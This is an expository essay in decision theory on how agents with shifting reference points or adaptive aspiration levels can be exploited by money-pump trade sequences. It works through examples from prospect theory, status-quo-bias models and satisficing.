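# Money Pumps Against Reference-Dependent and Adaptive Aspiration Levels

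## Money pumps, reference points and aspiration levels explained

A money pump is a sequence of trades, each of which an agent willingly accepts, that leaves the agent where it started but with less money. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test preferences, because preferences that lead an agent through such a sequence seem to have something wrong with them. In the classic cases, the preferences stay fixed during the trades. But people and firms often judge outcomes against a level that moves. An investor compares a share's price with what she paid for it, and a manager compares this year's profit with a competitor's. When the level moves, the agent's ranking of the options can change too, and an exploiter may be able to sell the agent the same thing twice.

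### The three-option pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar to switch. It owns A. An exploiter offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The exploiter then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar, and the agent accepts both trades for the same reason. It now owns A again but has three dollars less, and since its preferences have not changed, the exploiter can start over.

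The example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, which credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the idea. A department head offers Mr S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr S. thinks one step in rank outweighs $500 but $1,000 outweighs two steps. So he pays $25 to move from assistant to associate professor, and another $25 to move from associate to full professor. But he prefers the assistant professor's job to the full professor's, so the department head offers to arrange that move too.

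Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. He also doubts that the 1955 paper was meant to show Mr S. paying for something he could have kept for free. Its explicit objection is the simpler one that Mr S. prefers another job to whichever he picks, so his preferences leave him no rational choice.

The usual money-pump argument claims that an exploiter can take money from an agent with cyclic preferences, and that this proves the preferences irrational. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz defends the first claim but doubts the second, because someone who compares options on several dimensions may have good grounds for cyclic preferences, and those grounds remain good even if the consequences are bad. Gustafsson accepts the second claim. He holds that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could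 have kept for free, and that preferences that would force an agent to do this in even one possible situation, however unlikely, are irrational in every situation.

Both treatments assume that preferences do not change over time. Davidson and colleagues considered the reply that valuations do change, and responded by treating x today and x tomorrow as different alternatives. Preferring x-today to y, y to z, and z to x-tomorrow is then not a cycle. They also granted that each of Mr S.'s choices might reflect a coherent ranking he held at that moment. This is partly why they interpreted preference as a lasting disposition, for which single choices are only evidence.

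An agent with a moving reference point can have a ranking free of cycles at every moment and still trade in a cycle, because its ranking changes between trades. It can swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and end up with what it started with, minus three dollars. This holds unless A bought back counts as a different outcome from A never sold, which is a question about preferences over whole histories.

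### Pumps against an agent that looks ahead

The obvious objection is that the three-option pump works only on someone who does not foresee it. Rabinowicz quotes Frederic Schick's remark that the agent "need not act as if he wore blinders". The objection has force because anyone can lose money to a person who knows more, and such a loss is not evidence of irrationality. In a fair test, the agent must know the whole sequence of offers in advance.

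An informed agent can reason backwards from the last offer. There it would hold B and be two dollars down, and it would pay the third dollar to get A. So at the second offer, giving up C really means ending with A and three dollars less. The agent prefers to keep C, and refuses. At the first offer, then, it faces a choice between A and C for a dollar, and it takes C. It trades once and stops with something it prefers to what it had. (If for some reason it liked A minus three dollars better than C minus one, it would refuse the first trade instead. Either way nobody pumps it.)

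Rabinowicz got round this defence by making the exploiter persistent. There are still three rounds, but the exploiter repeats any refused offer in the next round. In the last round the agent always trades, since nothing follows. Working backwards, the agent sees that refusing an earlier offer no longer ends the trading and only leaves it one step further back in the cycle when the rounds run out. Three trades lead to A minus three dollars and two trades to B minus two dollars, and the agent prefers the former. So it accepts every offer, knowing the outcome, and ends up back at A with three dollars less.

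This pump has a weak spot. The agent must work out what it would do after a refusal that its own reasoning calls irrational, and it is unclear why it should trust itself to reason well from there. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove the difficulty by turning the offers round, so that accepting any offer ends the sequence. The agent owns A. The exploiter proposes, in this order:

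1. Pay a dollar and keep A, with no more offers.
2. If not, swap A for B.
3. If not, swap A for C.

At the third offer the agent would take C, so at the second it is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first it is therefore choosing between B and A minus a dollar, and it pays the dollar to keep A, which it already had. If the preferences still hold with a one-cent difference at any price level, the agent will pay more than a million dollars at the first offer when the list of offers is long enough.

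Foresight alone therefore does not protect an agent with fixed cyclic preferences from money pumps. It may protect an agent whose preferences shift with a reference point, depending on how they shift.

### Reference points and loss aversion

A reference point is the level against which an agent counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. The best-known theory built on it is prospect theory, the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out, a person values changes from the reference point, and total wealth drops out. With x as the change in dollars, their median estimates give this value function:

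- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

The exponent below 1 makes each further dollar of gain or loss matter a little less. The factor 2.25, written λ, is the strength of loss aversion and means that a loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what prize would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202.

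The theory also weights probabilities. A chance p of a gain gets the weight w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This overweights small chances and underweights large ones, so a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 13% and a 95% chance about 79%. All these figures come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, whose individual answers were noisy, so they are better used as an illustration than as universal constants.

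Suppose someone must choose between a sure $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. The two rows below differ only in the reference point.

| Reference point | Value of the sure $100 | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 57.5 | 44.5 | the sure $100 |
| $200 | −129.5 | −108.2 | the gamble |

Someone who starts from nothing sees a sure $100 as a gain and takes it rather than gamble. If they had already counted on $200, they would see the same $100 as a loss and gamble to avoid it.

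An exploiter can profit from the reversal. With the reference point at $200, the formulas imply that this person would pay $5 to swap the sure sum for the gamble. If the reference point dropped to zero before the coin landed, she would pay another $5 to swap back, and would hold the sure sum again but be $10 poorer. The exploit therefore depends on what moves the reference point, and nothing in the formulas makes it drop like that. Tversky and Kahneman treat the framing of a choice as a separate stage that comes before valuation, and they say that no formal theory of it is available.

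### Aspiration levels, and what moves them

An aspiration level, or threshold, is a cruder device. It is the result an agent counts as good enough, and below it the agent looks for something else. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and knowledge usually take the first option that is good enough rather than look for the best one. He called this satisficing. A house seller with an aspiration level of $300,000 turns down $290,000 and takes the first offer of $300,000 or more, without asking whether a better one would have come the week after.

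An agent with a reference point grades outcomes by how far they lie above or below it, while an agent with an aspiration level only sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable. This coarser sorting gives some protection against money pumps, because if A, B and C all pass a fixed threshold, a satisficer who owns A has no reason to pay for a swap. But Simon also expected thresholds to adapt, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. If the threshold rises above A as soon as the agent owns A, the agent searches again, and an exploiter can charge for the search.

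Four things commonly move a reference point or a threshold: holdings, past results, expectations and rivals. People treat what they own as the baseline, so giving it up feels like a loss. A gambler might measure the evening against his best hour. A worker who was counting on a bonus can feel its absence as a pay cut, even if she has never received one. A firm that wants to match the best in its industry sets its threshold by its rivals' performance.

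Reference points differ in how much control they give an exploiter. If the reference point is the agent's current holdings, the exploiter moves it with every trade the agent accepts. If it is the agent's expectations, he must make promises the agent believes. If it is rivals' results, he can usually do little to move it unless he is the one who reports them.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

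How much an agent loses when its level moves depends on whether it foresees the move. A naive agent does not foresee that its preferences or threshold will change, so it picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will carry the plan out. Gustafsson distinguishes this from myopic choice, where the agent treats each decision as the only one it will ever make, but he shows that naive planning does not protect the agent in the three-option pump. The agent may plan to stop trading once it reaches B, but when it holds B, it pays a small fee to trade for A.

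A sophisticated agent foresees its later choices and plans around them using the backward reasoning described above. A resolute agent carries out its original plan even when it would now prefer to deviate.

Suppose a gambler plans to leave once he has lost $50, but will want to win the money back once he has lost it. If he is naive, he goes in and stays too long. If he is sophisticated, he may stay at home or leave his bank card there. If he is resolute, he goes in, loses $50 and leaves even though he wants to keep playing. A resolute agent can also turn down the offer to pay a dollar and keep A, because he can decide to refuse every offer and then do so. Gustafsson argues, however, that acting against one's present preference is itself irrational.

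### Four kinds of loss

Writers use "money pump" for several things that differ in how much the agent loses. One is a repeatable cycle, in which the agent returns to its starting point with less money and is ready to repeat the cycle. This happens to Mr S. and to anyone whose reference point resets after each round. Only the agent's wealth or ability to learn limits the loss.

The agent that pays a dollar to keep A loses it for nothing, but this happens only once, and the exploiter has no next step ready. Many costly biases are even further from a money pump. Someone who turns down an even chance to win $200 or lose $100 gives up $50 on average, and may do so every time the bet is offered, but she has paid nobody and no one has led her through a series of trades. Gustafsson likewise counts exploitation, but not a forgone benefit, as a sign of irrationality.

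An agent can also go on accepting offers forever even if its preferences contain no cycle. Gustafsson discusses an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little money to A. The agent can walk away with its winnings at any point, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay a penalty. Each acceptance looks right on its own and requires only a preference for more money over less. Gustafsson answers that an agent that foresaw accepting every later offer would refuse the first, so rationality cannot require it to accept them all. A threshold that rises after every success can also keep an agent without that foresight from stopping, because the agent always finds the next option worth having.

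Finally, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it makes a plan and later prefers to deviate from it even though nothing unexpected has happened. This does not always lose money, since a gambler who plays past the limit he set may still win. It becomes expensive when someone can charge the agent for the plan and again for the change of mind.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that this sort of reversal exposes an agent to a money pump if the agent knows that its preference between two options will flip whatever it learns in the meantime. Their argument concerns people who care whether the odds are known or unknown, and it assumes that preferences over outcomes do not change over time. A moving reference point can break that assumption, so the result does not carry over without further argument.

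## Formal models: when a moving reference point leads to a cycle of trades

Prospect theory in its usual form deals with gambles over money. Studying trades requires a version for goods, and *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) provides the standard one, in which outcomes are certain. A person chooses between bundles of goods, where one bundle might be two mugs and three chocolate bars. Her ranking of the bundles depends on her reference point, which is itself a bundle. As long as the reference point stays fixed, she behaves like an ordinary consumer: she can compare any two bundles, her ranking has no cycles, and she prefers more to less.

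Three assumptions say how the ranking shifts when the reference point moves. One is loss aversion. The other two say that a further unit matters less the further it lies from the reference point, and they cover gains and losses respectively (diminishing sensitivity). Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, report that, according to Kahneman, he and Tversky started from a simple special case, which adds up a separate value for each good:

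u(x, r) = v₁(x₁ − r₁) + v₂(x₂ − r₂) + …

Here x is the bundle, r is the reference point, and each v gives the value of a gain or loss in one good, with v(0) = 0. A bundle therefore has value 0 when it is the reference point. An agent whose reference point is its current bundle accepts any swap for a bundle with positive value.

Tversky and Kahneman left open what sets the reference point. It could be what a person owns now or what he usually consumes. For a man who buys a newspaper every morning and is about to buy today's, the reference point could be having no newspaper or having one. If usual consumption sets the reference point, the theory has the same form as models of habit formation. Munro and Sugden think current holdings are the better interpretation for someone who buys and sells over a short period.

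### A cycle through three bundles

Munro and Sugden show that an agent of this kind can trade in a circle. Their example has two goods and three bundles: (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), where (1,3) means one unit of the first good and three of the second. The agent values changes as follows.

| Change in units | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good | −14 | −13 | 12 | 13 |
| Second good | −18 | −10 | 9 | 17 |

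These numbers obey all the assumptions. Every loss outweighs the equal gain, and the second unit always counts for less than the first. The agent starts with (1,3) and takes whatever it holds as its reference point:

1. Swapping (1,3) for (2,2) gains one unit of the first good and loses one of the second: 12 − 10 = 2.
2. Swapping (2,2) for (3,1) is the same trade again: 12 − 10 = 2.
3. Swapping (3,1) for (1,3) loses two units of the first good and gains two of the second: −14 + 17 = 3.

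The agent likes every trade in the cycle but ends up with what it had at the start. In a market of such agents, goods would keep changing hands, and only transaction costs would slow the trading.

The example contains no money, but a fee can be added as a third good. Suppose the loss of a dollar counts as −1. If the exploiter charges a dollar per swap, the three gains shrink to 1, 1 and 2, so the agent still accepts each swap and returns to (1,3) three dollars poorer. The formula depends only on changes, so being poorer does not make the agent more likely to refuse, and the next round goes the same way. Continuing to measure its payments against its original wealth would not protect the agent, because under diminishing sensitivity the second dollar lost hurts no more than the first.

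This agent is naive. A sophisticated agent that knew the three offers in advance would foresee from (2,2) that taking (3,1) leads to (1,3). Relative to (2,2), (1,3) is worth −13 + 9 = −4 even before the fees, so the agent would refuse (3,1). It would pay one dollar for the first swap and keep (2,2).

### Holding the reference point still

If the reference point stays at one bundle whatever the agent owns, the same value numbers give the following results.

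| Reference point held at | Value of (1,3) | Value of (2,2) | Value of (3,1) | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) | 0 | 2 | −5 | (2,2) |
| (2,2) | −4 | 0 | 2 | (3,1) |
| (3,1) | 3 | −4 | 0 | (1,3) |

Freezing the reference point removes the cycle and so protects the agent from the pump. Each row is a plain ranking, and an agent that sticks to one row trades up to its favourite and stops. But the three rows have different favourites, and the model has no criterion for which row is right. The agent's final choice therefore depends on who or what fixed the reference point.

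The table also shows that testing the agent on two bundles at a time would not reveal the problem. An agent that has just swapped (1,3) for (2,2) will not swap back, because it now values (1,3) at −4, and it will not reverse either of the other two swaps for the same kind of reason. The exploiter does not have to hide any bundles either. The agent still cycles when all three are on offer throughout, because at each bundle it values the next one most.

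### Why the cycle needs diminishing sensitivity to losses

Loss aversion works against the cycle rather than causing it. In one full round, the agent gains the first good one unit at a time, which it values at 12 + 12 = 24, and then gives up both units at once, which it counts as a loss of only 14. On the second good, it loses 10 twice and gets 17 back. The agent therefore counts a net gain of 10 on the first good and a net loss of 3 on the second, for a total gain of 7, although it ends the round with the same goods it started with.

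The surplus arises because losing two units of the first good at once reduces the agent's utility by 14, only 1 more than losing a single unit. If the second unit reduced utility as much as the first, the total loss would be 26, the last swap would be worth −9, and the agent would stay at (3,1).

The cycle cannot occur if the value function v is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as one moves from large losses towards large gains. Loss aversion by itself fits this description, since a function with one constant slope for losses and a gentler constant slope for gains is concave. Over a full round, the changes in each good add up to zero. When v is concave and v(0) = 0, the values of changes that add up to zero can never total more than zero. But if an agent accepts every step of a round and strictly likes at least one, the total must be positive. Munro and Sugden note this result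 for strictly concave functions. Diminishing sensitivity to gains keeps the function concave because it also makes the slope fall, but diminishing sensitivity to losses makes the slope rise on the loss side, so the argument no longer applies.

Diminishing sensitivity to money can make a cycle of trades possible. In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) work with an agent who assigns a value of 1 to gaining a mug, −2 to losing a mug, t^0.8 to gaining t dollars, and −2 × t^0.8 to losing t dollars. She will sell a mug for $2.38, because 2.38^0.8 is just over 2. Selling 2,000 mugs one at a time brings in $4,760. She would then pay $5,600 to buy 2,000 mugs in a single purchase, since she values the loss of $5,600 at about −1,993 and the mugs at 2,000. This leaves her with the same number of mugs and $840 less. The exploiter makes a profit only if he sells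 back more than 1,024 mugs at once.

If both goods have the same exponent, no quantity is large enough to produce a cycle. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates (exponent 0.88 and λ = 2.25) and weights k₁ and k₂ on the two goods, the agent gives up b units of the second good for a units of the first only if k₁ × a^0.88 > 2.25 × k₂ × b^0.88. Raising both sides to the power 1/0.88 shows that every swap the agent accepts increases a fixed weighted sum of the two goods, and the same sum increases with swaps in the other direction, so the agent can never return to its starting bundle. The pump therefore needs either a very sharp drop in sensitivity, like the fall from 13 to 1 in the three-bundle example, or goods with different curves and an implausibly large number of mugs.

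### Weak acyclicity

Munro and Sugden concluded that diminishing sensitivity to losses was not worth keeping in a theory of consumer choice. It explained none of the effects that experimenters had found in choices between goods, and it allowed cycles for which they knew of no evidence. They rebuilt the theory with ordinary consumer preferences for each reference point and added a condition called weak acyclicity. Under this condition, if an agent can get from x to y by a series of swaps, each of which it is willing to make given what it holds at the time, it must not strictly prefer x once it holds y.

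"Willing" includes indifference. The condition therefore allows a cycle of swaps if the agent is indifferent to all of them, since nobody can charge it for those. It rules out any cycle with even one swap that the agent strictly wants, because someone could charge a fee for that swap.

Munro and Sugden defend weak acyclicity partly by analogy with standard consumer theory, which already forbids cycles of choice through the strong axiom of revealed preference. Economists such as Paul Samuelson defended that axiom by pointing to the money pump. Weak acyclicity extends the same ban to an agent whose reference point moves. Munro and Sugden also expect people who trade in markets to learn not to have preferences that others can exploit.

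Their psychological argument is that whatever makes people cling to the status quo should also hinder a cycle, since every step means leaving the status quo. This is convincing for two-step cycles, where the endowment effect makes the exploiter lose money. If someone wants $7 to part with a mug but would pay only $3 for it, an exploiter who buys the mug and sells it back loses $4. The argument is weaker for longer cycles, since the agent in the three-bundle example completes a cycle without ever reversing a swap it has just made. The point about learning is a guess about people, and a theory that assumes they cannot be pumped is not evidence for that guess.

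Suppose an agent can trade at fixed prices for as long as it likes, improves its position by its own judgment in each period, and captures more than a negligible share of the available gains. If its preferences satisfy weak acyclicity and the usual continuity and convexity conditions, its holdings converge to the set of bundles each of which is best when it is the reference point. Munro and Sugden call such a bundle a reflexive optimum. There may be several, and the agent can keep moving among them unless its preferences satisfy a stronger form of acyclicity.

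They also describe a family of agents that satisfy the condition without diminishing sensitivity to losses. Such an agent's ranking shifts with every trade, but its long-run utility function stays fixed, and every swap it accepts raises its long-run utility. The weighted sum plays the same role when the exponents are equal. An agent with a moving reference point is safe from cycles if some fixed measure rises with every trade it accepts, even if the agent never consults that measure.

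### How much consistency a moving reference point can survive

One might suspect that enough consistency would make the reference point irrelevant. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, tested this by adding demands one at a time. Their agent has a complete ranking for each possible reference point and chooses from a menu. Its last choice becomes its next reference point, and it does not foresee the change. They impose three conditions:

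- **No strict cycles.** An agent that chooses again and again from the same menu never comes back to an earlier choice if, somewhere along the way, it strictly wanted to leave what it held. This amounts to weak acyclicity.
- **Independence from the starting reference.** Repeated choice from a given menu leads to the same set of final options wherever the agent starts.
- **Independence from the order of presentation.** If someone splits the menu into parts, lets the agent choose within each part and then among the winners, the final options are the same as if the agent had seen the whole menu at once.

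The agent in the three-bundle example already violates the condition that rules out strict cycles. Independence from the starting reference is a much stronger condition. It requires that if the agent prefers x to y while it holds x, it must not prefer to keep y while it holds y, so possession alone cannot reverse its preference. An agent that meets both conditions also meets the condition of independence from the order of presentation.

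Even an agent that meets all three conditions can have preferences that depend on its reference point. Apesteguia and Ballester give an abstract example with three options, which could be ways of getting to work. A woman who walks to work prefers the bus to the tram, and prefers either to walking. Once she takes the bus or the tram, she likes them equally and may alternate between them, but she never wants to walk again. Whichever option she starts with, and whatever order she sees the others in, she ends up with the bus or the tram. But she prefers the bus to the tram only while she still walks.

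The reference point affects only her first choice, so an exploiter can gain very little from it, and just once. While she still walks, he might charge her slightly more for a bus pass than for a tram pass, and a week later she would see no reason to have paid the difference.

### Status quo bias blocks the cycle

The commuter's reference point barely affects her choices. At the other extreme, an agent strongly attached to whatever it has is also safe from cycles. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) proposes a model built on the axiom that owning an option can, roughly speaking, only count in favor of choosing it. If the agent would choose y from a menu while holding something else, it chooses only y from that menu while holding y.

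Apesteguia and Ballester show that such an agent has no strict cycles. Suppose it starts with s, makes some swaps from a fixed menu and returns to s. In the last swap it chose s while holding something else. By the axiom, s is then the only thing it chooses from that menu while it holds s, so it would never have left s. The axiom also implies the stronger result that the agent trades at most once from a fixed menu, because whatever it swaps into becomes its only choice.

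An exploiter might try to get around this by changing the menu and showing one offer at a time. The later paper by Masatlioglu and Ok shows that this fails for any finite set of options. An agent that satisfies their axioms behaves as if it scored every option on several criteria. It leaves the status quo only for an option that is at least as good on every criterion, and among those it picks the one with the highest total score. Every swap therefore raises the total, so no series of offers can bring the agent back to where it started.

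Masatlioglu and Ok show that loss aversion need not give the same protection, although economists often treat it as the cause of status quo bias. Their agent has the mug and money values above, starts with nothing, and chooses between a mug with $100 and $103 alone. The first option is worth 1 + 100^0.8 = 40.81 and the second 103^0.8 = 40.76, so she takes the mug and $100. She is then offered the $103 in exchange for what she has. She would now be losing a mug and gaining $3, which is worth −2 + 3^0.8 = 0.41, so she accepts, which means that owning the first bundle made it less attractive to her.

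She has changed her mind, but her trades don't form a cycle. To get the mug back she would have to give up $3, and she values that swap at about −3.8. The cause is again diminishing sensitivity, this time to gains, since an extra $3 seems smaller on top of $100 than on top of nothing. According to Masatlioglu and Ok, the additive form of Tversky and Kahneman's model respects status quo bias everywhere only if gains and losses each have a constant slope. They note in a later paper that published estimates of the model all show some diminishing sensitivity.

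### Whoever sets the starting point sets the result

An agent with status quo bias cannot be pumped, but others can easily steer its choices by setting the default. Suppose an employee judges two pension funds on low fees and on service. Fund A scores 5 on fees and 1 on service, and fund B scores 3 and 4. With no default, she adds up the scores and picks B, by 7 to 6. If her employer has already enrolled her in A, she stays there, because she leaves the status quo only for something at least as good on every criterion, and B is worse on fees. An employer who earns a commission on A can therefore keep her in it by making A the default.

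She loses the fund she would otherwise have chosen, but she pays nobody for a swap, and the employer cannot cause further losses by offering her more swaps. From then on, she accepts only offers that are better than A in at least one respect and no worse in the other. Her loss depends on how bad a default she can be given, and the model's only limit on this is that she will leave a default that is worse than some alternative in both respects.

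Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such an agent can stop depending on its starting point only by giving up its status quo bias. Given any two options, an agent that follows the axioms of the 2005 model either keeps whichever it holds, so the starting point decides the outcome, or ends up with the same one whichever it starts with. If it ends up with the same one for every pair, a single ranking describes all its choices and the reference point has no effect.

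Agents without status quo bias can also be steered by changing which options are available. In another of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, a person who has never taken a drug prefers a small dose to none, and none to a large dose. Once used to the small dose, he prefers the large one. He ends up on the large dose if all three options are available, but takes none if the small dose is removed. His consumption only ever rises, so he never cycles, but he accepts two steps that lead to a dose he would have refused to take directly. The agent with the three bundles does the same during its cycle. It values (3,1) at −5 from its starting point, but gets there through two swaps that it likes.

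## Formal models: thresholds that follow past results or rivals

If an agent's reference point is its current holdings, it changes only when the agent trades. An aspiration level can also change while the agent does nothing, because last month's results come in or a competitor does well. An exploiter can therefore prepare offers and wait for the level to change, without having to shift it himself.

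### How a threshold moves

The usual rule moves the threshold part of the way towards the latest result:

new threshold = old threshold + s × (latest result − old threshold)

The speed s lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the threshold never changes, and at 1 it always equals the last result. If a shopkeeper wants to take $100 a day, takes only $50 and has a speed of 0.2, she will want $90 tomorrow. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel 2002) uses this speed in its main simulation. The threshold is a weighted average of its starting value and all later results, so it always stays between the lowest and highest of these.

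An agent that follows its rivals sets its threshold using their average result instead of its own. Dixon's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2000) reports that Palomino and Vega-Redondo used this version for a population of players who meet at random. Under this rule, a rival's success can raise the agent's threshold even if the agent's own situation has not changed.

The economist Reinhard Selten, at first with Heinz Sauermann, developed aspiration adaptation theory for agents with several goals. A firm may care about profit, market share and cash reserves without having any rate at which it would trade one for another, so it sets a separate threshold for each. If it can meet all of them, it raises the most urgent one by a step. If it cannot, it lowers the one it minds lowering least. It stops when it can meet all its thresholds but could not do so if it raised any of them another step. The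 theory describes a procedure and includes no claim that the result is optimal. Two firms with the same opportunities can stop at different thresholds because they started from different ones. But raising one threshold never lowers another, so the thresholds can return to their starting levels only if something forces the firm to lower one along the way.

Rosenfeld and Kraus (2012), in *Modeling agents based on aspiration adaptation theory*, looked for this procedure in how people said they would solve two simple optimisation problems, in programs that others wrote for the same problems, and in negotiations over five or six issues. The overwhelming majority of people and programs used key elements of the theory, even where they could have computed the best solution. This supports the theory as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't show whether such agents lose money to an exploiter.

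### A pump with one safe and one risky option

If all the options are sure sums of money, a moving threshold cannot produce a strict pump. The agent pays for a swap only if the sum it has is below the threshold and the sum it would have after the fee is at or above it. Every such swap therefore leaves it with more money, however the threshold moves between swaps, so no series of them can return it to the sum it started with.

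Gambles change this. Suppose the agent maximises its chance of reaching the threshold, and there are two options:

- R pays 110 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing.
- S pays 55 for sure.

The agent holds R and its threshold is 50. An exploiter offers to replace R with S for a fee of 5. Then a rival earns 100, the agent's threshold rises to 100, and the exploiter offers the reverse swap for another 5. Fees are subtracted from the agent's result.

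| Offer | Threshold | Chance if it refuses | Chance if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap R for S, pay 5 | 50 | 0.4 | 1 (55 − 5 = 50) |
| Swap S for R, pay 5 | 100 | 0 | 0.4 (110 − 10 = 100) |

The agent strictly prefers to accept both offers and ends up with R minus 10. The first swap is a good deal on average, since R is worth 44 and S is worth 55, but the agent loses that gain in the second swap.

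A threshold fixed at 50 prevents the swap back from S to R, which would cut the agent's chance of success from 1 to 0.4. A threshold fixed at 100 prevents the first swap, from R to S, which would cut that chance from 0.4 to 0. No fixed threshold allows both swaps, because each position then has one fixed chance of success, the agent strictly wants only swaps that raise this chance, and paying fees cannot make R more likely to succeed than it was at the start. As with a frozen reference point, the chosen level determines whether the agent ends up with S (at 50) or keeps R (at 100).

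In this example, a threshold that moves slowly is more dangerous than one that jumps. If the agent moves only a fifth of the way towards the rival's 100, its new threshold is 60. It holds S and has paid 5, so it has 50 and still falls short. Because it treats a near miss as a complete failure, it will pay heavily for another chance to reach the threshold. R now clears the threshold by a wide margin, so the exploiter can charge 45 for the trade back, since 110 − 50 = 60. The agent ends up with R minus 50.

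### What limits the loss

With thresholds of 50 and 100, the exploiter can never take more than 10 in total, because the agent accepts S only while its fees add up to 5 or less, and R only while they add up to 10 or less. These limits are the slack, the distance between what an option can pay and the threshold, and they cap the total however the exploiter divides it up. If the rival does badly after the first round and the threshold returns to 50, the agent holds R and has already paid 10. It refuses S, which would leave it with at most 45. Smaller fees allow more rounds. At a fee of 1, the agent completes three rounds and pays 6, then refuses the seventh swap because it would leave only 48.

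The cap disappears if the threshold falls as the agent loses money. After one round the agent is 10 poorer. If it writes this off and lowers its two thresholds to 40 and 90, it is in the same position as at the start and will pay another 10. This cycle can repeat, and after twelve rounds the agent has paid 120 for a gamble that can pay at most 110. Keeping its thresholds fixed was the agent's only protection, even though people often regard lowering one's sights after a loss as healthy realism.

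### Seeing the second swap coming

Now suppose the agent knows that its threshold will rise to 100 and that it will then swap back. Accepting the first offer leads to R minus 10, and refusing it leads to R. Both have a 0.4 chance of success, whether the threshold is 50 or 100, so the agent has no strict reason to make the first swap.

This protection is limited, because the agent has no strict reason to refuse either. The 10 it would lose is within the slack, so the loss doesn't affect its chance of success. The agent needs a further rule, such as keeping the money when the chances are equal.

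Foresight helps even less if the rise is uncertain. Let q be the probability that the rival succeeds. By the present threshold, the first swap gives the agent a success chance of 1 − 0.6q, which is higher than 0.4 unless q is 1. Even if the rise is 90% likely, the agent has a 46% chance of success if it swaps and a 40% chance if it keeps R. So it swaps, and nine times out of ten it will pay to swap back. The bet is reasonable by the agent's own standards but usually turns out badly. The exploiter is guaranteed only the first fee unless he knows more about the rival than the agent does. An agent that plans the movement of its threshold in advance does not face this uncertainty.

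### The satisficer that doesn't mind paying

A plain satisficer is indifferent among all the options that pass its threshold and does not maximise its chance of anything. This indifference exposes it to a weaker money pump even if its threshold never moves.

Suppose the agent's threshold is 50 and it holds A, which is worth 80. The exploiter offers B, also worth 80, in exchange for A and a fee of 1. The trade would leave the agent with 79, which is acceptable, so its rule doesn't require it to refuse. The exploiter then offers A back in exchange for B and another fee of 1. After thirty swaps, the agent holds A again but has paid 30. This leaves it with 50, and one more fee would take it below the threshold.

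The pump is weaker because the agent has no more reason to accept a trade than to refuse it, so the exploiter can only hope that it accepts. Munro and Sugden's weak acyclicity condition allows cycles of swaps to which the agent is indifferent, on the ground that nobody can charge for them. That reasoning holds for an ordinary consumer, who always prefers more money, but not for a satisficer, who is just as content after paying a small fee.

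A tie-breaking rule stops the pump if it makes the agent keep what it has unless that falls below the threshold, because the agent then refuses the first swap. The status quo axiom that Apesteguia and Ballester analyse has the same effect. A preference for more money among acceptable options would also work if A and B were both sums of cash, but it may fail if they are two flats. The agent may have no preference between flat A and flat B minus a dollar, and then none between flat B minus a dollar and flat A minus two dollars.

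The rule makes the agent pass up free improvements, which is a forgone benefit but not a money pump. The rule also doesn't stop the trades between R and S, because the agent strictly wants to make each one.

### Escalation without a cycle

Some agents keep moving forever without returning to an earlier choice. Apesteguia and Ballester describe one that considers only amounts between a third of its current consumption and three times as much, and takes the largest available. Starting from 1, it moves to 3, then 9, then 27, and after ten steps it consumes 59,049. It meets their condition against strict cycles because it never returns to an earlier choice, but it has no final choice. On a finite menu, it stops at the largest amount.

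The example contains no prices, and if more is better for the agent, each step is a gain. The steps harm the agent when someone charges for them, or when the agent gives up something at each step that it will miss later. A test that checks only for cycles would not detect a problem with this agent.

The averaging rule cannot produce such an escalation by itself, because the threshold never rises above the best result so far (or above its starting value, if that was higher). For the threshold to keep rising, either the results must keep rising or the agent must aim beyond anything it has achieved, as some language models do when they raise their goals while gambling. If agents instead aim at the best result anyone has ever achieved, the threshold stops rising, but somebody is always dissatisfied and looking for something else if not everyone can do that well at once.

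### Learners that play against each other

In most of the literature on moving thresholds, two such agents play a game repeatedly, and no one trades with them. The usual game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

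*Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) gives each player a threshold that follows its own past payoffs and occasionally gets a random jolt. A player repeats its last action if the payoff met the threshold. Otherwise it may switch, with a probability that depends on how far the payoff fell short. Karandikar and colleagues prove that both players end up cooperating most of the time if thresholds adapt slowly enough and jolts are rare enough.

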